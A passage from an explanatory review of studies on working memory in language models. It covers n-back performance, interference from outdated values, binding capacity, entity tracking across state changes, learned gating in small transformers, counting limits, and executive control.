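The person has to keep the last two letters in mind, in order, and replace the older one each time. The second "f" is called a lure because the same letter appeared three places earlier instead of two. The last "k" is also a lure because it repeats the letter just before it. Someone who remembers seeing a letter recently, but not exactly where, will wrongly call both of them matches.

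The first claim of a human-like limit concerned ChatGPT. In experiments from 2023, Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the task to GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each $n$ from 1 to 3, the model went through 50 series of 24 letters, eight of which were matches. The researchers mainly scored it by its sensitivity,

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

The hit rate is the share of matches that the model calls matches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it calls matches. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0. A model with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a $d'$ of about 1.

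The model's $d'$ fell steeply as $n$ increased and was around 1 at $n = 3$. The researchers had chosen 1 as their threshold, so they concluded that the model had a capacity of about three. They noted that people's performance typically drops at $n = 3$ too. A stricter threshold would have given a smaller capacity. GPT-4 did far better, but the researchers did not test it beyond $n = 3$ because of the cost.

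Another of their results already suggested that performance depends on more than the number of items. In a different version of the task, the model had to compare positions of an X in a grid. It did better with larger grids than with a grid of nine cells, although it had to remember just as many positions. In a larger grid, the X returns to a recent position less often by chance, so there are fewer lures. Gong and colleagues suggested reduced interference as a possible reason.

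### Models that do a different task

A low score is evidence of limited memory only if the model is doing the task it was given. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, used the same letter series but asked for answers such as "f and e are different", which reveal the earlier letter that the model retrieved. Each trial began with a complete worked example. The table gives the share of retrieved letters that were correct:

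| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The Qwen model almost always named the letter one place earlier, as in the 1-back task, whichever $n$ the instructions specified. Even with short practice series and immediate feedback, it never gave two correct 2-back answers in a row within ten attempts. A psychologist would conclude that a person who answered this way had misunderstood the instructions.

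Gemma usually began a 2-back series with the right task but had drifted towards 1-back answers by halfway through. Its own earlier mistakes seem to have contributed, because when Hu and Lewis filled in 1-back answers for the first letters, Gemma became more likely to keep giving them.

Llama 3.1 70B clearly understood the task. At $n = 10$, it still named the right letter 57% of the time, and 72% of the time when the prompt included worked examples for every $n$ from 1 to 10. Choosing one of the 20 letters at random would give about 5%. (The accuracy of its "identical" or "different" judgements is less informative, because always answering "different" would be right two-thirds of the time.)

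These results undermine the claim that GPT-3.5 has a capacity of about three, but some of the errors may still involve working memory. Keeping to a goal is part of working memory in theories such as Engle's. Gemma's drift resembles the errors of the patient RJ, who kept giving responses that no longer applied.

### Dispersed attention or mixed contents

To find out what causes errors when the task is clear, Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, trained much smaller transformers directly on the n-back task. Their main network had one layer, one attention head and no MLP. For each $n$, they trained 50 copies on 800 series and tested them on another 200. As training progressed, the attention weights gradually concentrated on the letter $n$ places back. The researchers measured how dispersed the weights remained by their total entropy,

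$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{24}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\log a_{ij}.$$

A position adds nothing to the total entropy if it puts all its attention weight on one letter, and about 3.2 if it divides that weight equally among 24 letters. As $n$ increased, entropy rose and accuracy fell. Gong and Zhang concluded that dispersed attention may cause the capacity limit.

That is only a correlation, in a network far simpler than any language model. Most versions with a second layer or more heads got over 95% of the answers right. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a two-layer transformer can learn to solve working memory tasks perfectly, while pretrained language models still make human-like errors. They attribute these errors to overlap between the representations of different items, which makes it hard to isolate the right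 one.

Gong (2026), who led the ChatGPT experiments, later tested both explanations in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, giving the n-back task to 15 pretrained models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. The prompts included three solved series and the correct answers to all earlier letters, so the models could not copy their own mistakes. Their median $d'$ still fell from 2.57 at $n = 1$ to 0.91 at $n = 4$ and 0.52 at $n = 6$. In 76 of 90 cases, their answers fitted the intended $n$ better than any other. At $n = 2$, they accepted a median of 79% of lures that were one place off, but only 4% of other non-matches.

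When a model missed a true match, its most important heads had usually attended to the right letter. They gave a neighbouring letter more weight in only 16% of misses at $n = 2$, 7% at $n = 3$ and 8% at $n = 4$. With lures, the heads mostly attended to the wrong letter, as expected of heads that search for a repeat of the current letter. But the residual stream still contained the information needed to reject the lure. A probe on the activations could distinguish matches from lures almost perfectly at $n = 2$, and it correctly classified 95% of the lures that the models had accepted.

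Gong then sharpened the attention of the three most important heads, which raised $d'$ by a median of only 0.05. Partly removing the letter identity of every earlier item except the right one raised $d'$ by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and $n$. It raised the score of the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, from 1.60 to 3.38 at $n = 3$, above its normal score of 2.42 at $n = 2$.

A simple calculation illustrates why removing other letters can help so much. Suppose the right letter separates matches from non-matches by an amount $S$, while the other letters shift this separation by $\beta$ and add random variation $\sigma_D$. If $\sigma_z$ is the remaining noise and the researcher removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the other letters' content, then

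$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}.$$

Lures make $\beta$ negative because they push non-matches towards "match". With $S = 3$, $\beta = -1$ and both kinds of noise equal to 1, $d'$ is 1.4 with no content removed and 2.2 with half of it removed. Sharpening a head removes only the unwanted content that the head itself adds, and other heads and layers may add more. The formula doesn't explain why removing half the content worked better in the experiment than removing all of it.

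The large improvement from removing competitors is limited evidence that mixed contents cause many of the errors. Gong had to tell the software which letter was correct, so the software did part of the selection for the model. Removing competitors would also help a model whose attention was too dispersed, since the neighbours it attended to by mistake would no longer have clear identities. The small effect of sharpening and the location of the model's attention when it missed a match are better evidence for mixed contents.

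### Earlier and later values

Competition between similar items is even stronger in the test by Wang and Sun, in which models had to report the latest of many values. The stream mixed 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", and each received between 3 and 400 values. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of updates $U$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a - b\log U.$$

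The step from 10 to 20 updates therefore costs about as much as the step from 100 to 200.

More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the number of entries fixed and varied only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% right with two categories and less than 5% with all 46. Longer input can't explain this difference. Less than 5% of 46 is at most two correct values. If accuracy fell log-linearly in between, as the researchers report, the model would have got about five values right when asked for ten, which is too many for a memory with two slots. It apparently gave fewer correct answers in total when it had to report more categories.

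This is puzzling if the model searches the window separately for each answer, because a question about "tools" shouldn't make "visual art" harder to find. The instructions named the categories before the stream began, so the model may have prepared answers for a few of them while reading. The answers it had already written may also have interfered with later ones, and the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

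Accuracy also depends on the order of the updates. When Wang and Sun arranged them in strict sequence instead of mixing them, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold and then dropped to near zero. The same kind of model therefore failed both suddenly, as expected of fixed slots, and gradually, as expected of a shared resource, so we can infer little from either pattern about how the model stores information.

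Accuracy also fell when the values got longer. With ten words joined into one value, every model scored below 40%. Wang and Sun compare this with Baddeley's word-length effect and see it as evidence for a single limited resource. But a large drop doesn't require a shared resource, because a model that gets each word right 90% of the time, independently, would reproduce all ten only 35% of the time.

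Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used similar streams to compare two directions of interference. They asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value of each category. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300 values, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model did better with the first value over all lengths combined. People usually show the opposite pattern in tests of this kind, because new material disrupts older memories more than older material disrupts new ones.

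Across the 39 models, the correlation between scores on the two questions was only 0.21, although 39 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. It should have been higher if both questions measured a single memory capacity. Larger models were better at recalling first values but not significantly better at recalling the latest ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 186 out of a maximum of 188 for first values and 22 for the latest.

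Some results are hard to explain by any memory limit. When each category had at least 200 values, a session's accuracy on the latest values tended to be either above 85% or below 5%, although every session used the same kind of stream. In 42.5% of the errors on this question, the model gave no value. One small Llama model got 0% of first values right with three values per category and 76% with 300. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that these sudden changes occur because attention settles on a single winner. But a model that gets nearly all 46 answers right in one session and nearly all wrong in the next may have interpreted the task differently in each, or failed to answer in the expected form.

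### How many pairs a model can keep apart

Tests that involve updating deliberately add competition. A simpler measure of capacity is the number of unchanging pairs a model can keep apart, such as which person has which task. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) separately varies the number of pairs $K$ and the length $D$ of the unrelated filler text after them. The model then has to give the task for one randomly chosen name.

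They defined capacity as the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway from the model's score with one pair to chance, which was 4%. In 11 models with up to 3 billion weights, this capacity $K_{50}$ grew with the number of weights $N$ approximately as

$$K_{50} = c\,N^{0.82}.$$

Doubling a model's size raises its capacity by a factor of about 1.8. In a broader test of 29 models with up to 12 billion weights, capacity ranged from 3 to 24 pairs, the most the test could measure. Size mattered less there. Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion weights. Qwen2.5 rose from 3 pairs at half a billion weights to at least 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. The median was 3 pairs for models developed with pre-2023 methods and 16 for newer ones.

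The result also depends on the test. OPT-1.3B had a capacity of 10 in the broader test but 38 in the other, so neither number can be a memory span in the usual sense of a fixed property of the model.

Filler text harmed recall too. With eight pairs, median recall across eight models fell from 54% without filler to 20% with 256 tokens of it. But filler also made a single pair harder to recall, even with no other pairs to confuse it with. Median capacity fell by almost half when measured against recall of one pair without filler, but hardly changed when measured against recall of one pair with the same filler. The drop may therefore reflect a general difficulty in retrieving anything after filler, rather than a reduction in the number of pairs the model can distinguish. Adding pairs also made the text longer, so Ravulapalli and Chadha did not completely separate the effect of the number of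 pairs from that of length.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), a study of nine models, suggests what might go wrong when models retrieve such pairs. It used texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" A model can answer by looking for a person in the second clause, looking for the person linked to "pie", or following a direct pointer to "Ann". The researchers transplanted residual vectors from other texts, which made the three methods point to different answers.

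With 20 groups of names and objects, Gemma 2 2B relied mainly on the clause's position when the answer was near the beginning or end. In the middle, the position signal spread over neighbouring clauses and accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, so the model relied more on the other two methods. Confusing neighbours resembles accepting a lure in the n-back task. Ravulapalli and Chadha also found that an item's position predicted errors better than the overlap between different names' vectors did.

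### Four reasons for a wrong answer

When a model names an outdated value, the right one may be missing, or a similar value may have won at retrieval. The model may also have misunderstood the task or been unable to carry out the computation. Recall scores alone can't always distinguish between these explanations. To demonstrate this, Ravulapalli and Chadha suppose that a pair is still stored with probability $s$, that the model can reach a stored pair with probability $a$, and that it otherwise guesses correctly with probability $b$. Recall is then

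$$p = b + (1-b)\,s\,a.$$

If chance is 4% and recall is 52%, $s \times a$ must be 0.5. The model might have lost half the pairs, or it might have kept them all and reached only half. More recall scores of the same kind can't decide between these, but other evidence can:

| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The information is missing | The right answer can't be recovered from the text or the activations | Unlikely for the n-back task, where Gong recovered it from the activations |
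| A competitor wins | Errors are mostly similar items, and weakening those items helps | Strong for lures and outdated values |
| The model does another task | Its answers fit that task consistently | Strong for the weaker models of Hu and Lewis |
| The model can't do the computation | It fails even when retrieval is easy, and written steps help | Possible for tasks that require rearranging items |

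In these tests, the last value of "tools" is always in the context window, but the model may never have computed that it is the last one. When a model succeeds with two categories, it has evidently computed which value is last in each.

Difficulty with computation is most plausible as an explanation for poor scores on backward digit span, in which a person repeats a list of digits in reverse. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* found that 15 models recalled lists almost perfectly in the original order, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to reverse them. Copying forwards is easier for a transformer because the last few digits it has written match a run in the original list, and the next digit follows that run. In reverse, it has to find the digit that came before the one it just wrote, which may occur several times in the list. The failure could therefore come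 from the computation or from choosing among repeated digits.

Having too few layers is probably not the main reason models do badly on the test of updated values. If it were, written reasoning should help, as it did in the test where people swap objects. Wang and Sun compared four reasoning models with similar models that answered directly, and only one reasoning model did better. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 once each category had more than 12 updates. The reasoning models could complete the test only up to about 100 updates, but within that range, writing more did not reliably help.

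### Which part could be limited

The context window was not full in these experiments, and its tokens did not change. The cache also normally keeps their keys and values, so the limit is more likely to be in how attention selects among those entries, or in what happens to the selected information in the residual stream.

Outdated values compete for attention weight just as other text does in a long window, and this could produce a curve like the one Wang and Sun measured. With $n$ earlier values that each score $s$ lower than the latest one, the same softmax formula gives the latest value a weight of

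$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\ln n-s}}.$$

When $s = 3$, the weight falls from 0.91 with two earlier values to 0.67 with ten and 0.17 with a hundred. The weight follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of $n$, and the curve is nearly straight in the middle. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted recall with a curve of the same kind, although its steepness varied between models. Many other processes produce S-shaped curves, so the similarity doesn't prove that softmax is responsible.

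The n-back results point more to the residual stream, because Gong found that heads often selected the right letter before the model gave the wrong answer. A vector that combines the right letter with several others may be too ambiguous for later layers to use. The residual stream is also a plausible place for a limit like that of Cowan's focus of attention. Only about six unrelated words were active at once in the J-space, but nobody has shown that this limit causes the errors in these memory tests.

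### What newer models score

Newer models do much better on many human memory tests. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) found that all the models tested had near-perfect memory in ten tasks, including digit span, without instructions to imitate people. Telling the models about human memory limits usually made little difference, but they became more human-like when they had to use an external memory with a limited capacity.

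Similarly, *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) found that large models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro were usually too accurate to pass for human and almost never accepted false statements. Randomly deleting some of the information brought their overall accuracy closer to people's, but the items that were difficult for the models still differed from those that were difficult for people.

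Interference from outdated values persists, but it varies widely between models. The newest models with named scores in the comparison by Chattaraj and Raj are GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, both of which now have successors. Claude scored 178 out of 188 for first values and 170 for the latest. GPT-5 scored about half as high for the latest values as for the first. The GPT-5 figures need some caution, because the paper lists an almost perfect score for first values alongside an accuracy of only 38% with 300 values per category. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) also conclude that modern systems can substantially reduce interference between associated items. A severe limit is therefore not inevitable in current models.

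### Retrieval failure as a human limit

Interference theories hold that competition between items at retrieval is one cause of the limit on human working memory. Under these theories, someone who names Ben instead of Cara may still have the information about Cara in memory, and the error still counts as a limit of working memory. This weakens the objection that a language model's failure to use words still in its context window looks more like misreading a page than forgetting.

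In one experiment, Wang and Sun changed only the number of categories the model had to report. This comes close to the functional test for limited capacity. By that test, some models have limited capacity whether or not the right word is still in the context window.

The models also handle competing items differently from people. Wang and Sun cite experiments in which people's accuracy stopped falling after a certain amount of earlier material, apparently because they could break outdated links. They also cite evidence that people can deliberately forget such material. Telling models to forget earlier values raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and many errors then involved values just before the instruction. Adding a fake exchange in which the model seemed to have already answered a question about the earlier values worked much better. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did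 as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

Xiong and colleagues found that memory scores correlate with general ability in models, as they do in people, and *Backward Digit Span* reports a similar correlation with scores on two reasoning tests. But larger and better-trained models tend to do better on almost everything, so these correlations are weak evidence that memory capacity limits a model's reasoning. A more convincing test would reduce interference within one model and measure whether its reasoning improves.

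## Maintenance and updating when stored entries stay fixed

A standard transformer never changes the keys and values of earlier positions, so old information can compete with new information. The model doesn't have to refresh these entries, as a person has to rehearse a phone number, but it also can't replace "Ben" with "Cara" in an entry it has already computed. (Models with state-space layers are a partial exception because those layers rewrite a fixed-size state at every token.) A standard transformer has to update information in one of two other ways.

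### Adding an entry or working it out again

The model can add a new entry and later select it over the old one. While processing "Ana gives it to Ben", it can store an entry that encodes "Ben has the key". The next sentence adds an entry that encodes "Cara has the key", and an attention head at the question mark has to select the newer entry.

Alternatively, the model can store only what each sentence reports: Ana gave the key to Ben, and Ben gave it to Cara. When a question comes, it works out who has the key, and it has to repeat that work if there is another question.

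| | Adding an entry | Working it out at the question |
|---|---|---|
| Stored after the third sentence | "Ben has the key", "Cara has the key" | "Ana to Ben", "Ben to Cara" |
| Work at the question | Select the newest entry | Combine the handovers |
| Main risk | An older entry wins | The model runs out of layers or combines the handovers wrongly |

Selecting the newest entry is harder than it sounds. The entry for Ben can't indicate that it is out of date, because the model computed it before the key moved on. The head has to go by position, or by something extra in the newer entry. Suppose a head lowers the score of each entry by 0.1 for every token of distance, and the updates are 30 tokens apart. Each value then scores 3 less than the one after it, and the newest gets a weight of

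$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-3}+e^{-6}+\dots} = 1-e^{-3} \approx 0.95,$$

however many older values there are. But the same rule takes 100 points off a fact from 1,000 tokens ago, even if nothing has changed it since. Real heads follow more complicated rules, but they also have to favour recent entries without losing old ones that are still correct.

### Silent storage that doesn't fade

A cached entry is inactive until a query matches its key. In this respect it is more like activity-silent storage in the brain than like neurons that keep firing.

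The similarity is limited because the strengthened connections in Mongillo's proposal return to normal within seconds unless the neurons fire again, while a cached entry stays the same for as long as the software keeps it. A head can read the entry repeatedly without changing it. The brain can also use the same connections for one item after another, so a new item may alter what remains of the last one, whereas a transformer adds separate entries for each token.

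A magnetic pulse to a person's head can revive a silent memory, even though the pulse carries no information about the remembered item. A transformer's attention head, however, can retrieve one item only with a query that matches that item's key better than the other keys. If a query matches every key equally well, all entries get the same weight, and the attention head gets only the average of their values.

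Some researchers instead compare keys and values with episodic memory, the long-term memory for particular events. Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* how this differs from working memory. Episodic memory holds a great deal, but similar earlier material can interfere with it. In working memory, only the current content matters. A cache keeps all the earlier content too, so a transformer has to learn to act as if only the latest value counted.

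### Gates in a small transformer

Soni and colleagues tested whether training could produce this behaviour. They started from models of the brain in which separate groups of prefrontal neurons hold items in memory, and the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, help open and close gates to these groups. Input gates control whether an item enters memory and where it goes, while output gates control which item affects the response.

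The task, adapted from one for people, has two registers that each hold one symbol. In every trial, the model has to decide whether a new symbol matches the one in a given register. The new symbol then replaces the old one only if the instruction is "Store". Suppose register 0 starts with F and register 1 with R:

| Instruction | Register | New symbol | Symbol in that register | Answer | Register afterwards |
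|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0 | K | F | Different | K |
| Store | 1 | F | R | Different | F |
| Ignore | 0 | F | K | Different | K |
| Ignore | 1 | F | F | Same | F |

In the third trial, recognising F from the trial before isn't enough, because that F is in the other register.

The researchers trained transformers with two layers, two heads per layer and no MLPs on 100,000 sequences of ten trials. They then took a model that made no errors and ran it on pairs of sequences that differed in one word. They copied only certain keys or queries from one run into the other.

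Copying the keys from a trial in which "Ignore" had replaced "Store" made the model stop attending to that trial. Changing the register in the keys of the latest relevant trial moved attention to the symbol that the model had stored in the original register before that trial. Changing the register in the current trial's query made the model attend to the symbol in the other register. These edits changed the model's answers as predicted in every case.

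Soni and colleagues conclude that the keys act as input gates and the queries as output gates. "Input gate" is a loose description, because the model stores keys and values for ignored symbols too, and the keys only make those symbols hard for a head to find. The second edit also shows that the older symbol was still available, which it would not have been if the model had overwritten it. This small transformer therefore updates by adding entries and selecting among them.

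The gates appeared only when the task required them. In an easier version, each register had its own set of symbols, and the symbols to ignore formed a third set. Models learned this version without developing input or output gates. In another version, the registers still had separate symbols, but the model could no longer tell from a symbol whether to ignore it. Models then learned input gating but not output gating.

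Even on the full task, only 5 of 20 training runs reached perfect accuracy. The others scored at least 94%, some of them without reliable gates, so a high score alone is poor evidence of gating. The gates helped with new combinations. Models trained on the full task were right 99.7% of the time when they met a symbol in a register where they had never seen it, compared with 77% and 89% for models trained on the two easier versions.

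With three registers, accuracy fell to 95.4%. Training for twice as long didn't help, but training first on two registers did. Soni and colleagues compare this to human capacity limits, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of learning which gate to open and when, not to a lack of space. The drop supports that comparison only modestly, since the runs with two registers averaged only about 98%.

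A large language model learns under very different conditions, because ordinary text has no register numbers or "Store" instruction. The model has to infer from "Ben gives it to Cara" that Cara replaces Ben. The researchers call their study a proof of concept and note that it covers a single task. It shows that a transformer can learn gates that aren't built in, but not that GPT or Claude learned them.

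### Boxes and objects in larger models

The larger models that researchers have examined seem to rely more on working out the answer when they reach the question. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three pretrained models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by changes such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Each model then had to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

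If a model kept a running record, its activations should show where every object is, whichever box the question is about. In the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, linear probes correctly identified where the objects in the text were less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that only had to determine whether an object was in the box named in the question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

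The model didn't work through the changes one by one in successive layers either. If it had, the box's earlier contents should have been easiest to detect in lower layers, and they weren't. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant information in parallel once they reach the question. Linear probes can miss a record that the model stores in another form or spreads over several positions, but the models' errors also suggest that they kept no proper record.

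The models handled "Remove" by marking the object as removed, without linking the mark to a particular box. If the hat is in Box 3, "Remove the hat from Box 0" should change nothing, but because of the mark, a model may omit the hat from Box 3. CodeLlama made this mistake in 84% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 49%. Erasing the mark in a single layer corrected more than half of these errors in both models.

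When the text described removing a peach and then putting it in another box, CodeLlama left the peach out 62% of the time, compared with 1% for Llama. Llama, the larger model, can evidently combine some changes in the right order. CodeLlama dates from 2023, and current models may do better on the other tests too.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how four Gemma and Llama models handle text that swaps the contents of two boxes. In one example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock before the swap. By copying activations between runs, they found that information about the sock reached the answer directly from its first mention, not through an updated record of Box R. Information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence, but had its strongest effect where the model was about to answer.

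They conclude that the original pairs stay as they are and that the model changes only which one it looks up. After the swap, when asked about Box R, the model looks up the original entry for Box S and finds the sock. When asked about Box S, it looks up the original entry for Box R, and for any other box it still uses that box's own entry. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. This method combines both strategies, because the swap sentence adds new information but the model applies it only when asked a question.

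Neither study rules out running records in general. In both, the question came last, so tracking every box would have been mostly useless work. In Li's experiments, models stored a conclusion in later cache entries, which suggests that they sometimes compute a result early.

### Adding up changes

In the key example, the last sentence alone names the current holder, whereas a running score depends on every change. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on such scores. In one problem, Leo starts with 15 points, gets 2 from Carol, loses 2 and then loses 3. The model has to reply with only the final number, 12, in at most 16 tokens.

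The models solved 84.9% of problems with a single change, but only 31.7% of those with three to seven. With 50 or more changes, no model got above 10%. When told to write out their steps and allowed up to 512 tokens, the models solved 88.0% of the problems with three to seven changes.

Some of this gain is unrelated to memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 under the strict token limit because it started explaining every time and ran out of tokens. With enough tokens, it got all 60 right. But GPT-5.2 kept to the format and scored 56 out of 60, then only 21 out of 140 on problems with 10 to 100 changes. Newer versions of both models have since been released.

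Replacing a value was much easier than adding to it. When each change gave someone a new colour, location or status, the models were right 90% of the time after three to seven changes. The comparison isn't exact, because these problems also required no arithmetic.

Hou and colleagues also asked for scores partway through a sequence. Accuracy was 53.3% for the score after a person's first change, 36.4% after the second and 30.0% after the third. The models don't seem to keep only the latest score, since they would then have lost the earlier ones. They may work out the score when the question is asked, which would explain the drop in accuracy because later scores require more additions. They may also store a total after each change, with each total less reliable than the one before.

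The researchers accept that final answers can't distinguish these possibilities while the full list of changes remains in the prompt. Their problems also don't require updating in sequence, because gains and losses add up to the same total in any order.

### Counting identical items

Counting is the simplest kind of running total. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the greatest length up to which it usually gave the exact number. The median capacity was 50 items and the maximum was 627, and accuracy typically collapsed within a narrow range of lengths. Capacity also depended on the symbols, as one model could count to 89 with commas between the items but only to 19 with section signs.

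Dai and Fan then compared 77 models with written reasoning switched on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the models typically used 224 times as many tokens when they reasoned. In a separate test, models followed four objects through a series of swaps. Written reasoning helped 12 of 13 models, and the typical model could follow 4.6 times as many swaps with it.

The researchers attribute the difference to what a written note can refer to. After the fourth swap, a model can write where each object is and continue from the fifth. In a row of identical items, a note such as "20 so far" doesn't identify the next item. This explanation is plausible, but a model could get around the problem by copying out the items and numbering them as it goes. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy such rows, and both did so accurately at lengths beyond those they could count. Some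 models improved with reasoning while others got worse, so how they use the written text must matter too.

The study also provides the best evidence for a running record. In open models, the researchers replaced the residual vectors at the last 8 to 12 items with those from a row of a different length. The visible text stayed the same, and more items followed. gpt-oss-20b then continued from the other row's count in 10 of 13 cases, and two other models did so in a little under half. The replaced positions must therefore have carried the running total, not only information about their own items.

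The evidence is weaker for objects. A similar replacement in Gemma 4 26B moved the model's answers towards the other history in 28% to 59% of questions, but a control edit did so in 13% to 39%. When the model could reason in writing, it reread the history and undid the effect in 38 of 39 cases. The model can apparently use a stored result for an immediate answer and recompute it from the text when it can reason in writing first.

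### Control without a central executive

Attention selects what a model reads, but researchers disagree about whether this amounts to control. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, say that transformers lack executive control. They tested language models on the Stroop task, which shows words such as "red" in a different colour and asks for the colour of the print. People have to suppress their habit of reading the word. The models failed as the lists of words got longer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on very short lists to 15% on lists of 40 words, according to Neuroscience News.

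GPT-4o could clearly follow the rule on short lists, so its problem was keeping to it. Gemma similarly drifted from the 2-back task to the 1-back task. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that language models have trouble suppressing automatic responses and adapting to changes, and that reasoning models don't fully overcome this. *Position* (2026), an essay on memory and artificial general intelligence, explains the trouble by arguing that models have little need for inhibition or task-switching until they have a long-term memory for events and take on projects that last for months.

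On the opposite view, control doesn't require a separate part that decides. A query depends on the task as well as the text, so the same cache entries can be used for different goals. In the line-length experiment, for example, the count entered the J-space only when the task required it. In Oh and Demberg's swaps, one group of heads determined where other heads attended to find the object. This view resembles Logie's proposal to replace the central executive with many distributed processes, and avoids the homunculus that critics saw in Baddeley's early model.

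A model can still control what it selects even though the weights that produce its queries stay fixed after training. People also learn how to control their memory, and in the brain models that inspired Soni and colleagues, gates learn from experience too. A more important difference is that people can notice an error and change their approach, while a transformer can't go back to an earlier layer within one forward pass and select something else. It can change its approach in written reasoning, where models sometimes stop and check a step, so the nearest equivalent of Norman and Shallice's supervisory system may be in the text as much as in the attention heads.

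If a single executive managed these tasks, a second task should compete for it. Dai and Fan tested this by having two models count while doing another task. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to follow a chain of references from one entry to the next, its counting capacity fell to 67% of normal, while simpler tasks of similar length left it at 90% or more. No other combination had such a clear effect, and applying a rule to a row of symbols lowered capacity no more than the controls did in either model.
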